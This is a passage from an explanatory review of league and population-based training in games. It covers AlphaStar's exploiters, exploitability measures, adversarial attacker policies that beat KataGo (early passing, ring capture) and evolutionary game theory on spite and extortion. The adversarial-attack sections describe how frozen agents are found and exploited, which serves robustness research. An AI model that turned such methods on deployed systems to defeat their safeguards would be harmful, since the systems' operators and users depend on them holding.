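The exploiters may instead have been falling behind the main agents. A main exploiter resets to the human-imitating policy after every attempt, while the main agents never reset. The gap it has to close therefore widens, and it may run out of time before it finds a weakness the main agents still have.

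Huang, Wu and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They built their own version of the AlphaStar league at Tencent and found that its exploiters became less effective over time. They kept the original kind of exploiter, which searched freely, and added new ones that each worked on a particular opening plan. Some of the new exploiters started from the latest main agent and refined a plan that agent often won with, looking for small errors in how it fought. Others started from the human-imitating policy and practised a plan that the main agent had hardly explored. With these exploiters, the main agent continued to meet evenly matched opponents.

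After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested the main agent from each league against every player in both.

| Main agent | Average win rate | Worst win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their version of AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| Their new system | 84.1% | 44% |

The first agent almost never beat one opponent, which its 70% average did not show. The new system also learned to predict its opponent's strategy and earned rewards for useful scouting, so the exploiters do not account for all of the improvement, though shorter tests suggested that they helped on their own. The AlphaStar version also had far less computing power than DeepMind's, so its 1% result does not show how the original would perform.

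DeepMind's own agent had weaknesses as well. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable it would be if the same opponents played it repeatedly. Huang and colleagues point to published games in which players at Grandmaster, the highest rank, beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They also had three professionals play 20 games each against a system of their own. That system led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins.

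The decline of the exploiters is weak evidence that the main agents had no serious weaknesses left, because an exploiter's failure is informative only if the exploiter was good at finding weaknesses.

### What if someone deployed an exploiter?

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) compares the league's exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise. Such friends try to expose the player's flaws, not to beat every possible opponent, which is why DeepMind says that "playing to win is insufficient".

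Exploiters can be fragile because nothing makes them fix their own weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues counted the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles, trios in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, a ratio of 15,000 to 1. The larger number of exploiters in the league explains only a small part of that gap. Judging by how often the system freezes them, main agents made up roughly 30% of the players, so there were only about 40 times as many possible trios with an exploiter as without one.

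Whether anyone would choose a main exploiter depends on how they test it. If they test it only against the three main agents, and it beats all three in more than 70% of games, it looks like the best player available. In real use it would meet opponents it had never trained against, and many of them might beat it easily.

If the AlphaStar league copied agents based on head-to-head results, instead of the ratings that DeepMind used in Capture the Flag, successful exploiters would replace the main agents they had learned to beat. The population would then consist of specialists and be vulnerable to the next exploiter. AlphaStar avoids this because its designers decided in advance which agents were meant for use, and an exploiter cannot become one of them, however often it wins.

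An earlier version of the league separated the roles less clearly. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), new agents branched off from existing ones, and each had its own objective, such as beating one particular competitor. For its matches against two professionals, DeepMind chose agents from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of players that is hardest to exploit. An agent that beats only one rival enters that mixture only if it helps the mixture as a whole.

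Still, a mixture of agents can be unexploitable even if each agent in it is easy to exploit. Suppose a league has three agents, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The Nash distribution picks each a third of the time, so no opponent can beat it on average, but anyone who knows which agent they face can win every game. DeepMind drew agents without replacement, so its opponents could not study one agent and then play it again.

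Exploitative strategies had some early success in the January league. Very quick surprise attacks with cannons or Dark Templars (units that can hide from the enemy) were popular at first, but agents dropped these risky strategies as training progressed, presumably because their opponents had learned to deal with them.

Designers can also make exploitation the goal. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of its own past versions and a fixed set of deliberately flawed players, which imitate common human weaknesses so that the agent learns to profit from bad play. PFSP with the default weighting would soon stop choosing most of these flawed players, because the learner would already be beating them. Other leagues have no exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing agent draws 75% of its opponents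 from its own history and the rest from 20 fixed policies, four of which learned only to drive fast laps and don't respond to other cars.

### Later leagues that breed their exploiters

A later StarCraft league did use copying, but among its exploiters. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's design on one map, with only Zerg players and a small fraction of the computing power. Within days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks. Exploiters that kept restarting from the human-imitating policy could hardly catch up with the main agent.

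Han and colleagues let new exploiters inherit what earlier ones had learned. In their first version, each new exploiter copied whichever past exploiter had the highest win rate against the main agent. This selected directly for exploitation, because an exploiter's fitness was its success against a single opponent. But if the training periods were too short, the league quickly filled with strong exploiters that used similar strategies, and the main agent's estimates of how well it would do changed sharply.

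The second version changed the copying rule. Each new exploiter was copied from one that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, with preference for the one closest to 50%. If none qualified, the new exploiter started from its original policy. Only the newest exploiter in each line could be copied, which helped to keep several different strategies going. All eight exploiters in the final 57-day run followed this rule, and they remained competitive with the main agent throughout. Some also began from networks that had specialised in a particular unit or strategy from human games.

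The finished main agent won all 24 games against two Master-level players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. Han and colleagues had also added hand-written strategic rules and a method for stabilizing learning, so the exploiters only partly explain these results. The two copying rules still show that a league can train exploiters without always copying the most exploitative one.

Bairamian and colleagues tried to speed up exploiters by changing their reward. An ordinary exploiter learns only at the end of a game whether its strategy worked. Theirs also uses the main agent's own estimate of how well it is doing. After each move, the exploiter loses a small amount of reward if the main agent rates its new position highly:

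exploiter's reward = game reward − αγ max_a Q(s′, a).

Here Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future reward from taking action a in the new position s′, and γ slightly discounts future rewards. α sets the size of the adjustment, which disappears when the game ends. In the fighting game For Honor, α was 0.01. If anything, the adjustment should discourage traps that work by making the main agent overconfident, because the exploiter receives a small penalty until the trap succeeds.

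With this reward, exploiters reached an 85% win rate against successive main agents 11 times in 24 hours, in each of three runs. The best main agent from these runs won 66% to 80% of its duels against the best main agents from three other leagues. But a larger number of successful exploiters did not always lead to a better main agent. In its best run, a league whose exploiters lost reward whenever they were hit produced more successful exploiters than a league that rewarded only wins, yet its main agent lost two-thirds of its duels against the win-only league's main agent.

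### Two ways of choosing a winner

The choice of score can also affect which agent is judged best after training. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained league agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the exploding kitten without a card to defuse it loses, so luck plays a large part. The leagues used the x(1 − x) weighting to choose 70% of opponents and chose the rest uniformly at random.

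Fifty agents then played a round robin, with 500 games between each pair. Ananda Kumar ranked them by total games won and by the number of opponents each agent beat in most of their games.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Rank by games won | 1st | 2nd |
| Opponents beaten | 38 of 49 | 47 of 49 |
| Rank by opponents beaten | 8th | 1st |
| Win rate against easiest opponent | 76% | 70% |
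| Win rate against hardest opponent | 37% | 49% |

Agent A won the most games because it beat weaker opponents heavily, which made up for its losses to 11 others. Agent B beat nearly every opponent, but by smaller margins. A training system that copied the agent with the most wins would have spread A's style. One that copied the agent that beat the most opponents, or the agent whose worst result was less bad, would have spread B's.

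The top 20 agents then played each other again, with 2,000 games per pair. Agent B now ranked first in both games won and opponents beaten. Agent A ranked second in games won but ninth in opponents beaten, because it beat 8 opponents and lost to 11. With the weaker agents gone, A had fewer opponents it could beat by a wide margin. The two rankings also disagreed about other agents, because in 15% of the trios from the top 20, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

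A's league had more varied fixed opponents than B's, and its starting network had learned from more varied teachers, so comparing A with B cannot show which difference mattered. In a cleaner comparison, only how often the learner had to play fixed opponents instead of its own past versions differed. Guaranteeing fixed opponents a larger share of the games improved results against every outside opponent, including two language models, whose win rate fell from 14.8% to 7.3%. But the agents trained this way finished 16th, 17th and last among the 20 league agents. Ananda Kumar ran each training recipe with only one random seed, so another run might give a different result.

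## Does training against many opponents make a player harder to exploit?

Training against many opponents can make a player harder to exploit, but in the clearest tests it made weaknesses harder to find without removing them. In some games, self-play against a single opponent has produced less exploitable players than methods that build up a pool of opponents.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is what the best possible opponent would win from it on average. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version that covers both seats in a two-player zero-sum game. If J(π₁, π₂) is player one's average result when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, the exploitability of the pair is

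½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum runs over every possible player one, π₁′, and the minimum over every possible player two, π₂′. The first term is the most that a new player one could win against π₂. The second is player one's result when a new player two does as much damage as possible to π₁. Averaging over the two seats removes any advantage of moving first.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock or paper with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.5, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and ties the rest. A player who chooses all three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

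In a small game, a computer can find the exact best opponent against a fixed strategy. It works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the opponent's best action at each decision and allowing for what that opponent can't see. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this in under two minutes for games with up to 29 billion states. Go has about 10^172 states, too many to compute an exact answer.

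For larger games, researchers freeze the trained player and train a new agent, the attacker, to beat it. This resembles what AlphaStar's main exploiters do, except that the frozen player can't adapt. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker wins 90% of its games, the best possible opponent would do at least as well. If it fails, the player may be robust or the attacker may have learned badly. Researchers therefore also report how much training the attacker needed.

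An attacker could also win by being the stronger player, which would not reveal a particular weakness in the victim. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker.

Ratings are a poor substitute for attacking a player directly, because they come from opponents who may never get to study that player over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge this limit in AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games.

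Testing a player against its own training pool has a similar flaw. If the pool contains only rock and scissors, rock looks unbeatable. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* criticizes most versions of PSRO for choosing new training opponents based only on results within the pool. A new policy can beat the current pool and still do little to reduce exploitability in the full game.

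### Adding opponents in two simple games

Earlier attacks had cast doubt on self-play. In simulated robot contests, attackers learned to beat self-play agents with only 3% as much training as their victims. In one game, the attacker had to stop the victim from getting past. The attacker fell over and curled into a ball, and the victim lost its balance. Further training against that attacker protected the victim from it, but not from a new attacker trained in the same way.

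Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that the victims had met too few kinds of attack. They trained a main player against several opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a fixed main player and training the main player against all the fixed opponents. Their procedure never replaces weak agents with strong ones, so despite the title, the experiment tests the number of opponents, not selection among them. After 25 million steps, they froze the main player and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

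One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a player trained by self-play. They needed longer against players trained with 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, and the time tended to rise with the number of opponents, reaching almost double the self-play figure at 80. Each further increase helped less than the one before.

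This protection required about 2 billion steps of training, 81 times as many as the main player alone, because all 80 opponents trained for as long as the main player did. The attacker needed fewer than 30 million steps. As a share of the defender's total training, the attacker's training fell from just under 60% to about 1.5%. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training is often acceptable because a defender may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against the system.

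Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained players on average. Against self-play players, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play could look more robust if the attack runs long enough. But Czempin and Gleave suggest that the attackers' training was unstable, and they found that self-play produced some players that were hard to attack and others that were easy.

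The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, only one of which is the real target. One player knows which, and the other has to work it out by watching. At first, attackers could not outperform the self-play agents they replaced. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other any of 50 signals, which did not directly affect the score. An ideal player would ignore an opponent's signals, but once signals were allowed, an attacker in the informed role did almost twice as well against a self-play player as that player's training partner had done. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the informed role suits attackers because the informed player can move in ways that mislead the other about the target.

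In Simple Push, training against two opponents was enough to make the main player harder to exploit. Attackers then needed at least as many training steps as the main player had taken, and training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. This is probably because Simple Push has only a few basic strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. If so, the number of opponents a player needs depends more on how many different strategies the game allows than on how many states it has.

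### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. The attacked network was about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and already much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

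Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing and repeated the attack. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, it won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

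Both attackers lose to amateur Go players. Human experts have learned the ring attack and can use it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small fraction of self-play games from positions that arise in the ring attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But a new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, using 6% as much compute as its victim. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board then prevented KataGo from recapturing. Another attacker used the ring attack again and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

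The next defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. Games from earlier rounds stayed in the defender's training data, so by the end it had in effect trained against a pool of nine attackers. The final defender could usually beat all nine with at least 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues then used less than 5% of the defender's training compute to train a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. This attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits.

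The nine attackers were less varied than their number suggests, because each continued from the one before and all of them captured rings. A person would see only slight differences between their attacks and find them about equally easy to stop. The defender learned to stop each version it met, but it did not learn to prevent ring captures in general. It might have learned more from a pool of unrelated attackers, but the experiment did not include one.

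As in Laser Tag, the training seems to have made some attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go research, reports that finding new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. The defended network was harder to attack at higher levels of search, but at 256 visits, the separate attacker was winning over 60% of games sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended network.

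For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. Their program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. They concluded that self-play itself was probably the cause, since playing an opponent with the same blind spot does little to correct it. KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis with the same amount of search. That is an improvement in ordinary play, at which KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacks succeeded.

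### Does self-play need a pool?

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies, and fictitious play and PSRO use a pool of past strategies to prevent this. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether such methods produce less exploitable players than generic policy-gradient methods, which train by self-play without a pool. They used Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

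For each of seven algorithms in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each. They then reran the best five with ten new random seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs across all games. Each run lasted 10 million steps.

The pool-based methods did not outperform the generic ones on exploitability and usually did worse. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases. PSRO found equilibria in some runs of one Hex game but did poorly in most of the others. In direct matches scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the generic methods beat PSRO by an average of 0.27 to 0.49 points a game. The 0.49 margin was in Liar's Dice, where the generic methods won about three games in four.

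One of the generic methods, magnetic mirror descent, shows how self-play can settle down without a pool. At each update it chooses the new strategy π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of an action A drawn from π, and KL measures how much two strategies differ. The first term favours actions with high estimated value. The second penalises differing from a reference strategy ρ, such as choosing every action equally often, and the third penalises large changes from the current strategy π_t. The numbers α and η set the strength of the two penalties.

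In rock-paper-scissors, the first term alone would make the player cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. The second term pulls the player towards an equal mixture of the three, so the cycling dies out. Other generic methods have similar terms, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have underrated these methods by making the pull towards randomness too weak.

These results count against the claim that self-play needs a population to avoid cycling. They are weaker evidence about populations in general, because four of the five games are much alike and the comparison used only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO. PSRO also trains a new policy for every addition to its pool, so the limit of 10 million steps may have hurt it more than the other algorithms. None of the seven algorithms was a league with dedicated exploiters.

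A league may also help by preserving strategies that are hard to discover, a benefit that these games don't test. Vinyals and colleagues note that discovering a strategy in StarCraft may require a precise sequence of thousands of steps, which an agent is very unlikely to find by chance. Once any agent has found such a strategy, a league can keep a frozen copy of that agent as an opponent.

Self-play without a pool of opponents is still improving. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy-gradient method whose players were over 15% less exploitable than those from several generic methods, with about 5% more computation. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

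In a more complex game, neither approach has come close to producing an unexploitable player. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports attacks on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. New attackers beat agents trained without a pool 96% of the time on one side of the screen and 91% on the other, and beat PSRO agents 97% and 88% of the time. The differences between the two kinds of agent are about the size of the measurement uncertainty.

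### Beating weak players and resisting strong ones

A pool often contains weak players as well as dangerous ones, so training against it can teach a player to profit from mistakes, which is a different skill from being hard to exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measures the two skills separately, using 43 programs from tournaments held in the early 2000s, some of them deliberately weak. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, which gives each side time to find patterns in the other's moves.

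One score is a player's average winnings per match against a randomly chosen program. The other is its average loss to whichever of the 43 programs does best against it.

| Player | Average winnings per match | Loss to its most dangerous opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg, a tournament winner | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL, a learning agent | 258 | 11 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
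| Random choice | 0 | 9 |
| The method behind DeepNash | About 0 | 20 to 40 |

No opponent can exploit the random player, so its loss of 9 is measurement noise, but it wins nothing on average, even against a program that always plays rock. To win more, a player has to respond to patterns in its opponent's play, and its responses can form a pattern that opponents can exploit. PhasenBott wins more on average than Biopic, but its worst loss is three times as large. As with the Exploding Kittens agents, which of the two a training system would copy depends on the score it uses.

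The same trade-off appeared when Lanctot and colleagues gave a learning agent more memory. The agent shifts towards moves that would have done better in the past. When it kept one record for all rounds, it won 48 points a match and lost 27 to its most dangerous opponent. With a separate record for each possible outcome of the previous round, it won 165 but lost 76. When it used the outcomes of the previous two rounds, it won 175 and lost 149.

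Greenberg shows that a player can do well on both scores, at least against these opponents. But a program's worst result within the pool tends to understate how exploitable it is. On average, the 43 programs lost 316 points to their toughest opponent in the pool and 420 to attackers trained specifically against them.

PopRL trained against the 43 programs and, in some matches, against another learning copy of itself meant to find its weaknesses. It was also trained to recognise which opponent it was facing. A similar agent that trained only against a copy of itself won 16 points a match, and its worst loss was 9. The mixed pool thus taught PopRL to win far more points from weak players while hardly increasing its worst loss to the 43 programs.

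Some of what an agent learns this way applies only to the opponents it trained with. In a related experiment, an agent that trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match from them. Agents that trained against only 33 won between 120 and 130 points a match from the other ten.

Poker gives a similar result. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* trains against deliberately flawed players as well as a league. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 betting units a hand from those flawed players, while an agent trained only in a league won about 0.03. It did no worse against equilibrium opponents, but that doesn't show that it is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium player doesn't adjust its strategy to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to one who learns to play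 paper.

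## Do small populations and selection by rank favour harming others?

Small populations can favour agents that harm others even when doing so lowers their own payoff, but this effect weakens quickly as the population grows. The effect is stronger when one act harms several players, or when agents are ranked by their lead over an opponent instead of by their own points. Most of the evidence comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy successful ones.

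### Why relative scores reward harm

A ranking doesn't change if every agent gains or loses the same number of points. A system that copies the top-ranked agents therefore rewards a high relative score, which an agent can achieve by lowering other agents' scores.

Suppose four agents have 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 4. The harmer now has 9 points, while the rival has 6 and the other two still have 10. Those three average 8.67, so the harmer is ahead of their average despite losing a point. If 30 agents start with 10 points each, the same act leaves the harmer with 9 and the other 29 with an average of 9.86, so the harmer falls behind.

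In a population of N agents, an act that costs its user c and takes h from one rival lowers the average score of the other N − 1 agents by h/(N − 1). The user's score relative to that average rises if

h/(N − 1) > c.

With c = 1 and h = 4, the left side is 1.33 for N = 4 and 0.14 for N = 30. The two sides are equal at N = 5, so selection favours harm of this size only in populations of four or fewer. Schaffer (1988) introduced this way of analysing finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, and concluded that stable behaviour in such populations is "spiteful", especially when they are small.

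The advantage doesn't shrink as harming spreads. Suppose k agents each harm one other agent chosen at random. A harmer loses c by harming and, on average, (k − 1)h/(N − 1) from being harmed by the others, while an agent that harms nobody loses kh/(N − 1) on average. The harmer's advantage is therefore still h/(N − 1) − c, whatever k is. In the population of four, harming would tend to spread until all the agents did it. Each would then lose 1 point by harming and 4 from being harmed, leaving it with 5 points instead of 10. The ranking would not show this decline, because every score would have fallen equally.

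However, Schaffer's condition compares an agent with the average of the others, whereas a ranking uses only their order. The harmer in the population of four finishes third, behind both bystanders, so a system that copied only the top agent would copy a bystander. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, discusses a similar case in which four players compete in two pairs. In one pair, a player gets −1 and its opponent gets −10, while both players in the other pair get 2. The player with −1 is above the others' average of −2, but Ireland doubts that players who are doing well would copy someone who has made a loss.

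Schaffer's condition still applies to rankings if the scores are noisy enough. When luck moves scores by much more than c and h, each point of advantage over another agent raises the chance of finishing ahead of it by about the same small amount. The harmer gains h − c points on its victim and falls c points behind each of the N − 2 bystanders. Its total advantage is h − (N − 1)c, which is positive exactly when Schaffer's condition holds. Selection by rank therefore favours costly harm in small populations mainly when luck strongly affects scores.

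### How small is small?

The populations in the experiments that introduced PBT had 10 to 80 agents, and the Capture the Flag system had 30. At these sizes, harming a single rival is rarely worthwhile. It becomes much easier to justify if one act harms everyone in a game with many players. Ireland writes out the comparison for N agents who play in separate games of n players each. If an act takes h from each of the user's n − 1 co-players, the condition becomes

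(n − 1)h/(N − 1) > c.

The table shows how many points an act must take from each co-player to make up for a cost of 1 point.

| Population | One co-player | Three co-players | Nine co-players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 79 | 26.3 | 8.8 |

In a population of 30, an act that loses the actor 1 point and takes 4 from each co-player is thus worthwhile if it harms nine players at once, but not if it harms three. Playing more games before each round of copying doesn't change this condition, because the actor's losses add up along with the harm.

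Ireland's main example is a market in which firms choose how much to produce. A firm that produces more than the amount that maximises its own profit lowers the price, which also hurts its competitors. Suppose each market has two firms, a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1%, and firms imitate whoever does best. With very many such markets, the profit margin settles at half the price. With two markets, and so four firms, it settles at a third. With a single market, it falls to zero because the two firms are trying to do better than each other.

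Population size stops mattering if the system scores each agent by its lead over its opponent. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a strategy spreads according to its own payoff minus β times its opponent's, where β, the "degree of spite", lies between 0 and 1. An act that lowers an agent's own payoff by c and its opponent's by h changes this score by βh − c. The act never raises the score when β is 0, but when β is 1 the score is the winning margin, and the act raises it whenever h is greater than c, in a population of any size. Schaffer's condition for one rival corresponds to β = 1/(N − 1), which is only 0.03 in a population of 30. At that size, scoring agents by margin instead of by their own payoff therefore encourages harm far more than removing a few agents does.

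Biologists disagree about whether to call this behaviour spite. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that harming others indiscriminately in a small population is selfish, because it reduces competition and so leaves the harmer with more surviving offspring. In their terms, an agent that gives up points but gets copied more often as a result is not spiteful. They show that true spite, which leaves the harmer with fewer surviving offspring, can evolve only if the harmer directs it at less related individuals. A population that trains by copying contains many close relatives, so an agent that could recognise its own copies could direct harm at everyone else.

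### How extortion works

Extortion strategies don't need to sacrifice anything to stay ahead. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered them in 2012 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give their defining property as

own score − P = χ(opponent's score − P).

The scores are averages per round over a very long match, P is the payoff when both players defect, and χ is a number greater than 1. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P is 1. An extortioner with χ = 2 therefore scores twice as far above 1 as its opponent, however the opponent plays.

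One player can enforce this alone, which seems surprising. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an example of a strategy with χ = 2 whose moves depend only on the previous round. The second column of the table shows its chance of cooperating next. The third column shows that chance minus its previous move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

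| Previous round: extortioner, opponent | Chance of cooperating next | Change from previous move | (Own payoff − 1) − 2(opponent's payoff − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 8/9 | −1/9 | −2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −1/2 | −9 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1/3 | +1/3 | +6 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is one eighteenth of the number in the last column. Over a long match, the changes must average zero, because the number of times the extortioner switches from cooperating to defecting can differ by at most one from the number of times it switches back. The last column must therefore average zero too, so subtracting 1 from the extortioner's score gives twice the result of subtracting 1 from the opponent's score. The opponent can affect how often each row occurs, but it can't change this relationship.

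Against an opponent who always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. The extortioner cooperates three-quarters of the time and averages 3.5 points a round, and its opponent averages 2.25. The opponent still has no better reply, because it can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's twice as much. When two extortioners meet, the amount each scores above 1 must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both score exactly 1.

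Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, also resists extortion. It makes both players' long-run scores equal, and equal scores satisfy the extortion formula only when both are 1. The table shows what each strategy in the left column scores against the others.

| Score of | Against extortioner | Against unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
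| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | 3 |

### Extortion in a population

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent in a match, but it does badly against other extortioners, which it meets more often as its strategy spreads. In a large well-mixed population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators, where x is the proportion of extortioners, extortioners average 3.5 − 2.5x points and cooperators average 3 − 0.75x. Extortioners therefore do better than cooperators and spread when x is below 2/7, and do worse and decline when it is above 2/7. The two types coexist at that proportion, where everyone averages 2.79 points, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators.

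Small populations can support somewhat more extortion, because an extortioner doesn't play against itself. The break-even share of extortioners is 2/7 + 8/(7N), which is 40% in a population of 10 and 32% in a population of 30.

Extortion is much less successful against tit-for-tat. In a population of two, an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player tie with 1 point each. Extortion loses once there are two tit-for-tat players, because they cooperate with each other. In a population of three, each tit-for-tat player gets 3 points from the other and 1 from the extortioner, an average of 2, while the extortioner averages 1.

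To test extortion against a wider range of strategies, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players tended to copy others with higher payoffs. They tried ten million new strategies, drawn at random from all those that depend only on the previous round, and measured how much time the population spent close to extortion. Only very small populations spent more time there than chance would predict, and with their settings extortion had no advantage in populations of more than ten players. Larger populations usually settled near win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Average payoffs rose with population size.

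Extortion also helped cooperation get started. In simulations with a few fixed strategies, a population of unconditional defectors could keep defecting for a long time. Extortioners earn the same as defectors in such a population, so they can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them if the population is large enough. In direct competition, win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner with χ = 2 if the population is larger than three.

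Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a different group of strategies, which they call generous, did even better. A generous strategy enforces a similar relationship, but around R, the payoff for mutual cooperation:

own score − R = χ(opponent's score − R).

A generous player with χ = 1.5 scores 1.5 points below R for every point its opponent scores below R. It never outscores its opponent, but two generous players cooperate and get R each.

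Stewart and Plotkin proved that, if payoffs only weakly affect who copies whom, selection in a population of N cannot favour replacing a generous strategy whose χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) with any other strategy. The limit is 1.25 in a population of 3, 1.73 in a population of 10 and 1.90 in a population of 30. In a population of 2 it is 1, so no generous strategy meets the condition. A successful generous player therefore can't be too generous, especially in a small population. When Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion, the populations evolved towards generosity. In simulations with all strategies that depend on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance, except when the populations were very small.

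But generosity may not last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) studied evolution by small changes and found cycles. Extortion helped large populations move from selfish to generous strategies, but other strategies could then undermine the generous ones. Players with longer memories may avoid this problem. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies strategies that use the previous three rounds to cooperate with one another without letting any opponent get ahead. The paper argues that these strategies are robust in populations of any size, but they are only a tiny fraction of three-round strategies, so a random search would seldom find one.

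Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also found an exception to the decline of extortion in large populations. If two separate populations play only against each other, extortioners never meet their own kind. In one simulation, 80 hosts each played against 25 symbionts of their own, and the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast as the hosts. The symbionts benefited at first, but the hosts eventually evolved extortion and took over 90% of the gains. When both groups evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. A league might have a similar effect in a social dilemma if it kept two groups separate and updated one much more slowly.

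### Larger groups favour extortion

These results concern two-player games. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, studied a game in which each member of a group contributes either 1 point or nothing to a common fund. Each contribution gives every member 0.75 points, including the contributor, who therefore loses 0.25 points by contributing.

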